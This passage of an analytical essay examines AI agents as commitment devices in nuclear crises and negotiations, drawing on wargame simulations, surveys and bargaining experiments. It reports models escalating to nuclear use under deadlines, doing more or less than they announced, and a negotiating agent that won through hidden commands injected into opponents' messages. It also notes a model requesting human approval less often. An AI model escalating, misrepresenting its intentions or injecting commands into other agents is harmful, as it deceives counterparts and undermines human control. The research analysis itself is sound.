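Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns.

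| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Actions close to what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

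(The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.)

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, in about 7 per cent of decisions. Even the most restrained model was therefore not a dove in the sense of being willing to concede. A government that wanted a delegate to offer concessions would apparently have to design it to do so.

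Claude came closest to having a fixed disposition. Its average action hardly changed when there was a deadline, and in 10 of its 14 appearances it peaked at exactly 850 on the scale. But a rival could not have learned this pattern from its announcements. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its steadiness did not guarantee success either. It won every game without a deadline but lost four of the six with one.

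### Threats and actions

The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. Payne gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat, so this doesn't show that the threats caused even those de-escalations. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the 27 per cent figure mostly describes that model.

GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. In one game, it warned that it would respond if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. While Claude was carrying out a limited nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 was still only announcing that it might consider using such weapons. Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was breaking.

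This is consistent with the table, in which GPT-5.2 kept to its announcements more often than the other two models, because those figures cover only what a model announced for the same turn, and GPT-5.2 usually announced something mild and then did it. Its conditional threats were about what it would do later if provoked. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible about half the time, but they had learned to expect restraint. Anyone testing a hawkish delegate would therefore have to provoke it and see what it does, since a delegate that writes convincing threats could still fail to carry them out.

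### When GPT-5.2 faced a deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it went from losing all four games against other models to winning six of eight. It reached the level of nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its appearances in games without one. A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

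In one game, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. On the next turn, one turn before the deadline, it chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war by accident in one other game. Gemini was the only model that chose it deliberately.

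Before resorting to nuclear weapons in another game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given it a high threshold for violence rather than an absolute limit, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the role of training. Restraint kept its options open while there was always another turn, but a deadline removed that advantage. GPT-5.2 kept some restraint even at its most violent, trying to spare cities and stopping short of the highest option.

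The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different stories, some of which encouraged violence. In one, success for both sides required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, all options had to be considered because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even after being told that it had to strike first to survive. That would suggest the deadline was responsible, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Either explanation is a problem for a commitment device, because in both cases the situation changed the disposition.

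Suppose a government used such a model as its hawk in the territory example, and that the chance it fights equals the share of games in which it reached nuclear use. That chance is 100 per cent when a challenge comes with a deadline, which would deter a rival, but 17 per cent when there is no deadline, well below the 40 per cent needed to deter. The rival would therefore avoid ultimatums and take the territory slowly. Anyone who relied on the model's overall rate of 64 per cent would wrongly expect it to deter a rival in any crisis.

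The delegate would be even worse as a dove. In the example of two states that fear a surprise attack, an ordinary leader attacks if the chance of being attacked is above about 12 per cent. If the rival thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the dispute would reach a deadline and the delegate would then strike, the rival would attack first. It would have most reason to do so shortly before the deadline.

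A delegate whose behaviour depends on the situation can still be predictable if both sides know what it depends on. A government could announce that its system becomes more aggressive when time is short, and a rival could plan around that. But nobody can list in advance everything else that might have a similar effect. Inspectors who watched a delegate show restraint in 20 crises without a deadline would have learned little about how it behaves under a deadline.

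People change course during a crisis too. In the second half of Lamparth and colleagues' game, an American weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese militia. The researchers grouped teams by their earlier actions and compared how often each group then acted aggressively.

| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a mild first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
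| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Human and simulated teams that began aggressively nearly always continued that way. Teams that began mildly were less likely to stay mild, especially those simulated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This suggests that an aggressive disposition would be easier to rely on than a mild one, though the evidence is limited to two moves in one scenario.

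### New versions

An update could change the disposition of a model that had passed every test. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, GPT-4's average escalation score was less than half that of GPT-3.5. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely than its successors to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to use that weapon only for targeting, but they made more use of intelligence gathering and cyber operations. GPT-4o was also more likely than GPT-4 to use special forces.

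Even models of the same generation can differ. Jensen and colleagues found that the small version of Llama 3.1 chose force at a rate about 26 per cent higher than the large version. A government that switched to the smaller version to save computing power could unintentionally get a delegate more inclined to use force.

There is some evidence that a developer's models behave similarly from one generation to the next. Payne had earlier run a large tournament of simple cooperation games with older models. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when others exploited them, and Anthropic's was flexible. He sees strong parallels with the nuclear games. If developers' training methods give their models a lasting style, a rival might reasonably guess that the next version will resemble the last, but that would be a weak basis for a nuclear threat.

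### Staying within its authority

A delegate also has to stay within the authority the government gives it. A dovish delegate, for instance, must not use weapons that the government has kept under its own control. None of the crisis simulations tested this directly, because the models were free to choose any available action.

The closest evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' game, in which teams could recommend that the ships hold fire until the president approved. GPT-4 recommended this less often when it received the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-4 did not exceed its powers, because it was only giving advice about who should control the weapons. But the result suggests that a government should check whether its instructions make a delegate less inclined to ask for permission.

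### What simulations can show

Nobody dies in these games, and the models lose nothing by starting a war. Researchers also invented the scenarios and the scoring. In Payne's game, the more forceful side usually gained territory, so a restrained model was likely to lose even if restraint would have been wise in reality. The game that Elbaum and Panter borrowed has the opposite weakness. It measures escalation but not whether a country achieved its aims, so a delegate that gave everything away would score very well.

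Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Payne's 21 games can reveal large differences but are too few to estimate small risks, and newer models have replaced the three he used. His results are therefore better evidence of how a disposition can fail than of how any current model would behave.

### Comparison with a fixed rule

A hard-coded rule avoids most of these problems. A rule that triggers a strike whenever foreign troops cross a certain line will do so throughout a crisis, however anyone describes the situation. Software updates don't affect it unless they change the rule itself or the sensors it depends on.

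A rule offers no way to question the information that triggers it. In one of Payne's scenarios, the models received a warning that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. In one game, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by pulling its forces back. It went on to win without an all-out nuclear war. A rule that launched on such a warning would have started an all-out nuclear war on the first turn.

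The models did not always show such judgement. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its rival that its own escalation had been unintended, even though the game prompted it to consider doing so. The models also treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. A delegate that treats every accident as an attack has little advantage over a rule in this respect, and it is harder to predict.

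A government could let a model choose its response but have separate software enforce an upper limit. A ban on anything above conventional war would have stopped GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, however close the deadline was. This would suit a dove, because the rival would need to trust the limit, not the model's disposition. A hawk would need a minimum response instead, which would bring back the weaknesses of a fixed rule.

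## Whether rivals back down when they face a committed agent

A rival may understand the delegate's disposition, believe that nobody can remove the delegate, and still refuse to back down. In the territory example, the rival holds back because 0 is better than −60. A real government might refuse because it resents the threat, feels bound to help an ally, or expects that yielding once would invite further demands. The evidence on whether rivals back down comes from surveys about imagined crises, laboratory games played for money, and negotiations between AI systems.

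### A nuclear threat with and without a human decision

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions and then tested the idea in three survey experiments. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

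In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military, and in the second, the AI system was switched on.

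Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British citizens, who each read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The third, in October 2024, used this softer wording with 117 British members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

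| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens, softer wording | 117 MPs, softer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

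In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's obligation to defend Estonia as a NATO ally and to some respondents' belief that Putin was bluffing. They also tested a vaguer threat, which was less credible and less effective than either explicit one. A state can therefore gain some credibility by making its threat explicit, without automating it.

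The softer wording may have weakened the effect on people's willingness to cross the line, though the difference between the first two studies could also be due to chance. In their August 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of both groups did not change their views.

They had also expected the automated threat to backfire on Russia by making Britons more afraid, more willing to spend on defence and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. The first study found no significant difference in any of these. An ordinary nuclear threat may already have alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

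The fear of accidents matters more for deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this fear could help the threatening state, because a frightened rival may back down. But a rival has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes it safer. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of holding back about as much as that of crossing the line. With the payoffs from the territory example, the risk of accidents would cancel more than 60 per cent of the added deterrence. If the harm from nuclear war far outweighs the value of the prize, it would cancel all of it. Backing down would still make sense if it ended the crisis quickly and Russia then switched the system off.

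### Why the MPs were more willing to back down

The MPs thought Russia was equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions, but fewer supported crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. Some may then have preferred to avoid the worst outcome, even if they thought it no more likely. But this uncertainty doesn't change the expected payoff. An MP who is certain of a 39 per cent chance faces the same average risk as one who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent. The explanation works if the MPs disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do, or if they reported the most likely figure instead of the average. Asking them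 how confident they were would help test this.

The other explanation is that a rival's leaders could more easily explain to voters why they backed down if the threat were automated and unprecedented. In that case, the leaders would have a better excuse to concede but would be no more afraid. The effect would probably fade as automated threats became familiar, and it would be weaker against a government that does not have to explain itself to voters.

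The result could also be partly luck. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 2 per cent of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two versions on three questions, and a standard correction for this requires a figure below about 1.7 per cent, so the result is borderline.

The public found the automated threat more credible, but the MPs did not. Leaders usually respond to survey experiments in much the same way as the public, according to a review of 162 paired experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. They conclude that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited, because politicians influence policy more directly than the public does.

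### What respondents did not have to judge

Respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system existed, which removed one of the main obstacles a real threat would face. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would struggle to prove it had automated its nuclear launches. It would also have an incentive to bluff, because falsely claiming to have automated them offers some of the benefit without the risk. They think such a claim would be more believable from a state losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his officers.

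They add that the rival need not be certain that the system exists, but doubt would presumably reduce the effect. If people thought there was only a 50% chance that it existed and adjusted their estimates in proportion, the gain of 12.3 points in the first study would fall to about 6. With a 20% chance, the gain would be about 2.5.

The imagined system was also a fixed trigger rather than an agent with a disposition. The survey compared it with Putin, whom few people consider soft. The MPs gave his own threat a 39 per cent chance of being real, whereas the defender in the territory example is certain to concede. A cautious leader might gain more by handing over the decision, but the survey does not cover that case.

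Respondents were more likely to stand firm because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and Putin had not carried out his earlier nuclear threats over Ukraine. Other features of the scenario made the threat more believable, such as Russia's history with the Perimeter system and its willingness to absorb enormous losses in Ukraine. The threat also protected conquered territory, and a state defending its own territory might convince a rival more easily.

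Finally, nobody who answered had to live with the consequences. The historical record of nuclear threats made for gain is less encouraging for the side making them. In 1999, Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change. Sceptics regard the resulting Kargil War as a failure of nuclear blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a broader study by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which used cases and statistics and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. None of those cases involved an automated threat, so they show how hard nuclear coercion is without automation, but not how much automation would help.

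### Laboratory rivals who would not yield

Players in laboratory experiments do bear small costs. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) paid 72 students in Berlin to play the owners and managers of competing firms that choose how much to produce. Fershtman and Judd showed that owners in such a market should want aggressive managers.

Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded the manager for profit and one that added a bonus for sales, which made the manager aggressive. Everybody saw both contracts before the managers chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. The owners chose contracts once a year for 15 simulated years. In two of the three versions of the game, the managers chose their output four times a year, which gave them time to learn how to respond to a given pair of contracts.

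The next table gives the profits in the market model the game was based on, where the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing.

| Situation | Output | Profit of the first firm | Profit of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither manager is aggressive | 20 and 20 | 400 | 400 |
| First manager is aggressive and the rival yields | 28 and 16 | 448 | 256 |
| First manager is aggressive and the rival does not yield | 28 and 20 | 336 | 240 |

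Owners chose the sales bonus in only 18, 16 and 27 per cent of cases in the three versions. In one version, no owner chose it in the last five years.

The owners were right to avoid using aggressive managers, given how the managers behaved. Managers who faced an aggressive rival produced much more than the predicted 16 units, and the aggressive managers produced less than the predicted 28. When the same firms met throughout, total output in these cases averaged 47.3 units instead of the predicted 44. At that total, even a firm producing 28 units would earn only about 356, less than the 400 it could expect with an ordinary manager.

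This result is hard to explain with the theory of delegation, because the rivals could see the commitment perfectly and the owners could not change it until the next year. One possible reason is that the rivals lost little by resisting. By producing 20 units instead of 16, a rival gives up 16 points of profit and reduces the aggressive firm's profit by 112. People who dislike falling far behind might accept that loss. In the territory example, a rival that resists a committed hawk loses 60, and in a nuclear crisis it could lose its cities. The result therefore applies best to confrontations in which a rival loses little by defying the delegate, such as a dispute over fishing rights.

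Owners may also have avoided aggressive contracts to cooperate with each other, since two aggressive managers leave each firm with only 288. Huck and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. But owners chose the ordinary contract more than two thirds of the time even when they met strangers, while players in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment cooperated with strangers only about 22 per cent of the time. Owners also chose the ordinary contract more often as the game went on in two of the three versions, whereas cooperation usually declines with experience.

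Results for mild delegates have not matched the theory either. In *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019), principals set incentives for agents in a game of strategic complements. In theory, they should have used those incentives to make the agents cooperative, but they did not. The agents were more cooperative than predicted anyway, which may be why the principals saw no need to encourage them. Likewise, a dovish AI would add little in a crisis if ordinary officials were already milder than the theory assumes, but frightened officials may not be.

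### Delegates in a simple bargaining game

Several experiments have used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy found that the proposer got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether the proposer had to use a delegate or chose to.

Commitment does not explain this result, because an offer in the ultimatum game is final whoever makes it. Huck and colleagues mention another explanation, that responders may be less inclined to punish the proposer because a refusal would also hurt the delegate. An AI delegate has no earnings to lose, so its principal would not get this protection. A rival might still resent a harsh offer less if it came from a machine, but the experiment used human delegates, so it did not test this.

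The responder, by contrast, did worse with a delegate whose instructions the proposer could not see. Fershtman and Gneezy think proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that a rival can infer a tough contract from the presence of an agent, but the proposers here drew the opposite conclusion. A government that installed a hawkish system and kept its instructions secret might therefore face larger demands than if it had no system, because the rival might assume that a machine would accept any deal better than war.

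People also lie about having delegated. In the ultimatum game studied in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the proposer could let a third party decide, or decide alone and claim that the third party had done so, and the responder could not check. Proposers lied often enough to support Schwartz and Horowitz's concern that governments would bluff about automation. A government could likewise blame its AI system for a harsh demand that officials had written themselves.

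Delegation may also cause more talks to fail. Face-to-face bargaining works very well in laboratories but often seems to break down in the real world. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) attribute the difference to the use of agents in most real-world bargaining. If that is right, judging a delegate only by its successful deals overstates its value.

### AI negotiators with tough and warm instructions

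The largest experiment on this with AI agents was a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

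The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). One set scored high on both, with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It told the agent to act like a therapist who listens and sympathises, but also to open with an extreme offer and never reveal its limits. Another set told the agent to deceive, threaten and never show weakness, and scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

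About 32 per cent of the chair negotiations and 31 per cent of the others ended without a deal. The next table shows how often agents at the extremes of each scale would fail to reach a deal, calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical estimates.

| Agent's instructions | No deal, chair sale | No deal, lease or job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and not dominant | 45% | 43% |
| Cold and dominant | 45% | 42% |
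| Warm and not dominant | 27% | 27% |
| Warm and dominant | 27% | 27% |

Dominance made no significant difference to whether agents reached a deal, but colder agents reached deals less often. A government that wants a firm negotiator may therefore avoid some breakdowns by making it polite.

When talks over a lease or job succeeded, the most dominant agents earned about 41 points more than the least dominant, out of roughly 1,800, and the warmest agents earned about 61 points less than the coldest. But when failed talks are included, the warmest agents earned about 259 points more than the coldest, on a base of roughly 1,200, because they reached many more deals. In the chair sale, neither trait had a significant effect on how much value an agent claimed.

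Failing to reach a deal would do more harm in a crisis than in a lease or job negotiation. If a settlement is worth 0.5 and war 0.3, as in the bargaining-range example, an agent that fails to settle 45 per cent of the time has to win terms about 13 per cent better than one that fails 27 per cent of the time to do equally well. The coldest agents in the lease and job negotiations won terms only about 3 per cent better than the warmest.

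These comparisons do not prove that warmth caused the deals, because the contestants chose their own instructions. One set of instructions, which scored zero for both warmth and dominance, told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. Entries like that would make cold agents look bad for reasons unrelated to warmth. Warmth and dominance together also explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in results.

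More importantly for delegation, the agents could not read each other's instructions. The competition therefore tested how a tough or friendly manner works in conversation, not whether a rival yields to a disposition it knows about. The stakes were also lower than in a crisis, since the agents could walk away and a failed chair sale harms nobody.

The agent that claimed the most value did so through commands hidden in its messages, not through its manner. The commands made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, which it then used to press for better terms. Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with. An ordinary AI negotiator that would settle for 0.3 would be very vulnerable to this tactic, since a rival that found out would offer no more. A committed delegate that will accept nothing below 0.7 loses nothing by revealing its limit, because its commitment works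 only if the rival knows about it. But it would still be vulnerable to commands that changed its behaviour.

The agent that performed best overall reasoned through its aims, limits and likely counterpart before the talks began. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and claimed more value than 93 per cent of the other agents. Careful preparation may therefore help a state more than an aggressive manner.

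In a separate part of the competition, 259 people took part in 1,550 negotiations against the agents. Participants' ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those of AI counterparts, which suggests that warm agents may leave a better impression on humans too. But these ratings measure satisfaction, not concessions. Payne's nuclear simulation resembles a crisis more closely, but it does not show that threats made opponents back down.

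### How many challenges the delegate has to prevent

In the territory example, a delegate who always fights is worth having only if it prevents at least 60 per cent of the challenges the rival would otherwise make. A reduction of nine percentage points, as seen among the MPs, would be enough only if the chance of a challenge was below 15 per cent to begin with.

However, the share of MPs who favour an action differs from the chance that their country will take it. Losing nine points would prevent the challenge if 54 per cent of them would otherwise have voted to cross the line, because the majority would become a minority, but it would not change the outcome if 70 per cent would have voted for it. A modest effect on opinion could thus decide a crisis in which the rival was already close to backing down, but it gives a state little reason to expect success against a determined rival.

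A better test would let one player hand a decision to an AI agent of known toughness, let the other player study the agent before responding, and make both players lose something if they fight. The market experiment in Berlin came closest to this, but it used human delegates, and their rivals mostly did not yield. Repeating it with AI agents while gradually increasing the losses from a fight would show how large those losses must be before people yield.

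## What happens when both sides delegate

A rival that faces a hawkish delegate can appoint one of its own. In the bargaining-range example, a state gained up to 0.2 by sending a hawk, but only because the other side kept an ordinary negotiator.

### Two delegates dividing one prize

Suppose again that two evenly matched states are dividing a prize worth 1, and that war would really cost each of them 0.2. Each now sends a delegate. The first side's delegate counts the cost of war as *d₁* and accepts no less than 0.5 − *d₁*. The second side's delegate counts it as *d₂* and gives up no more than 0.5 + *d₂*. A deal is therefore possible only if *d₁* + *d₂* is at least zero. If the delegates settle at the midpoint of these two limits, the first side gets 0.5 + (*d₂* − *d₁*)/2.

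| First delegate's cost of war | Second delegate's cost of war | First side gets | Second side gets | Could either side gain by changing its own delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 (war) | 0.3 (war) | Yes |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 (war) | 0.3 (war) | No |

Any pair of delegates whose costs add up to zero is stable, as long as neither cost is below −0.2. A side that switched to a tougher delegate would cause a war, and a side that switched to a milder one would get a smaller share. Across these pairs, each side's share of the prize can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the other side getting the rest, and nothing in the example favours one pair over another.

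It is also stable for both governments to choose extremely hawkish delegates. If the rival's delegate is at −0.3, a state can get a deal only by accepting 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 that war is worth to it. Each government's choice is then the best reply to the other's, although each would have had 0.5 without delegates. Baliga and Sjöström note the same pattern in a game devised by the mathematician John Nash, in which two sides simultaneously demand shares of a prize. The game has many equilibria. If both sides prefer war to getting nothing, in one of these equilibria they each demand everything and go to war.

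A state would much rather delegate first. If it visibly installs a delegate at −0.2, its rival can do no better than 0.3, which the rival gets by keeping an ordinary negotiator. (A careful government would stop at about −0.19, so that the rival strictly preferred a deal.) In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries choosing their leaders also end up with a hawk on only one side.

If neither government can see the other's choice, both may pick a hawkish delegate and end up at war. Against an ordinary negotiator, a hawk at −0.2 gets 0.7, while another ordinary negotiator would get 0.5. Against another such hawk, it brings a war worth 0.3, but an ordinary negotiator would also get 0.3. Choosing the hawk is therefore never worse for either government.

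A peaceful deal always divides the whole prize, so two hawkish delegates cannot get both sides more than an even split. If the chance of war is *w* and each side is equally likely to come out ahead in a deal, each averages 0.5 − 0.2*w*, which is less than a certain even split whenever there is any risk of war. Delegation by both sides helps them both only if it makes war less likely than it would have been between the governments themselves. Dovish delegates can do this in the crisis driven by fear, where two delegates that never struck first would keep a peace that both sides wanted.

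### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling described a buyer and a seller who each know the worst price the other would accept. The first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer when signed but doesn't affect the other person until it arrives, each may sign before receiving the other's letter. There is then no sale, because "both are bound to incompatible positions".

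AI delegates would create the same problem if governments could install them faster than their rivals could verify them. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. This corresponds to the pair at −0.1 and −0.1 in the bargaining example, which goes to war even though either government would have given way if it had known the other was committed.

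States have made incompatible commitments without machines. In the 1750s, France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to claim the land, though neither government wanted a war. Baliga and Sjöström cite a historian's account in which local decision-makers acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, the forces clashed, and neither side could back down. They see a similar sequence before the 1962 war between China and India, whose troops had been moving into the same empty mountain regions since the late 1950s.

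### Attempts that may fail

The economist Vincent Crawford modelled such collisions in 1982. In his model, each side decides whether to try to commit itself and how much to demand. Baliga and Sjöström describe the simplest version, in which an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. An attempt to commit through an AI delegate might fail if the rival knew that officials could still switch the system off.

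In the bargaining example, each side starts with half the prize. A committed side demands 0.7, the most an uncommitted rival would concede. Each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If both sides try and only one succeeds, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both succeed, they go to war, and if neither does, they stay at 0.5. Each side then averages 0.5 − 0.2*q*². A side that doesn't try while the other does averages 0.5 − 0.2*q*, which is less.

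| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of war if both try | Each side's average if both try | Average for a side that stands aside while the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.498 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.338 | 0.32 |

Each side gains by trying to commit whether or not the other tries, so both try unless the attempt itself has serious drawbacks. Both would be better off if neither did. A more reliable method of commitment makes the result worse, because war occurs only if both attempts succeed. A machine that nobody can recall raises *q*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, which makes it attractive to a single state but dangerous when two states have one.

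The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand not to try. Baliga and Sjöström assume they can't, because they follow Schelling in treating such moves as part of the bargaining. That assumption fits soldiers who occupy a valley overnight better than it fits an AI system that takes months to build and test. Governments could in principle agree before a crisis not to connect hawkish systems to their forces, but each would have to check that the other had complied.

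### When a costlier war is more likely

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a higher cost of war can make both sides more likely to commit. In their model, commitments never fail, but neither side knows what it would cost the other's leader to challenge the status quo. Some leaders gain from a challenge because it makes them look tough at home. If one side challenges, the other concedes as much as it would give up to avoid a war, but if both challenge, they fight.

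Greater losses from war make a clash worse, which discourages challenges. But they also increase what an unprepared rival will concede, which makes a challenge more rewarding. When the two sides are alike and moving first brings no military advantage, the second effect is stronger until each side's losses from war reach half the value of the prize. Beyond that point, the rival would already concede everything, so only the first effect remains.

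For example, suppose each leader's cost of challenging is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 1.5. The chance of war is then about 10 per cent if war costs each side 0.2, 16 per cent if it costs 0.5, and 12 per cent if it costs 0.9. These figures treat every piece of territory as equally valuable, whereas in the original model each additional piece is worth less. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations. Khrushchev helped the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

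On this account, the temptation to commit is greatest when a war would do serious damage, but not far more than the disputed prize is worth. This fits a conventional war over valuable territory better than a nuclear war. If moving first also brings a military advantage, war becomes more likely, because the side that moves first can extract a larger concession.

### A race to commit first

Since the first side to commit gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.3, each has a reason to commit before the other. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race. He argued that agents that decide everything by its expected consequences will threaten others who are likely to give in. They also give in to credible threats, so whoever commits first can largely control the rest. Governments choosing delegates could feel the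 same pressure to commit early.

A government gains the advantage of committing first only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own. A government that fixes its AI delegate's disposition in March has no advantage over a rival that does the same in April without having heard about it.

Hurrying also means committing before thinking the matter through. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each treats the other's request as bullying, and they fight an all-out war. In the bargaining example, one government might have its delegate refuse anything below 0.5, the share that matches its military strength, while the other has its delegate refuse anything below 0.55, the share it already holds. They would then go to war over a difference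 of 0.05 and lose 0.4 between them.

Kokotajlo considers several objections. The first is that a sensible system might foresee the danger and choose a better commitment. He replies that the race pushes it to commit before it knows enough to do so. The second is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI system could adopt a devastating commitment by changing its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that concern for its reputation might restrain the system less. People also do fight when no authority stands over them, and states are in that position. The third objection is that any system that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for other silly arguments, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He is not certain that the problem is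 big.

A government gains nothing by committing early if its rival cannot verify the commitment, so poor verification should slow the race to commit first. Better verification could speed it up. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AI systems could read each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments might become more credible and so more attractive. Being able to read each other's procedures would also make cooperative commitments possible, and the main proposals for avoiding a collision between the two sides' commitments rely on this ability.

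### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a computer program to act for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. In the bargaining example, both governments could give their delegates this program:

*If the other side's program is identical to this one, count the cost of war as 0.2. Otherwise, count it as −0.2.*

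If both governments use this program, the delegates bargain like ordinary negotiators and each side gets 0.5. If one government switches to anything else, it faces a hawk that demands 0.7, and it can get at most 0.3 through either a deal or a war, so neither government gains by switching. The programs only compare texts, so they avoid the endless loop that could arise if each had to predict the other's decision before making its own.

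Tennenholtz uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with copies of itself will cooperate, even if they play only once. He then proves more generally that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

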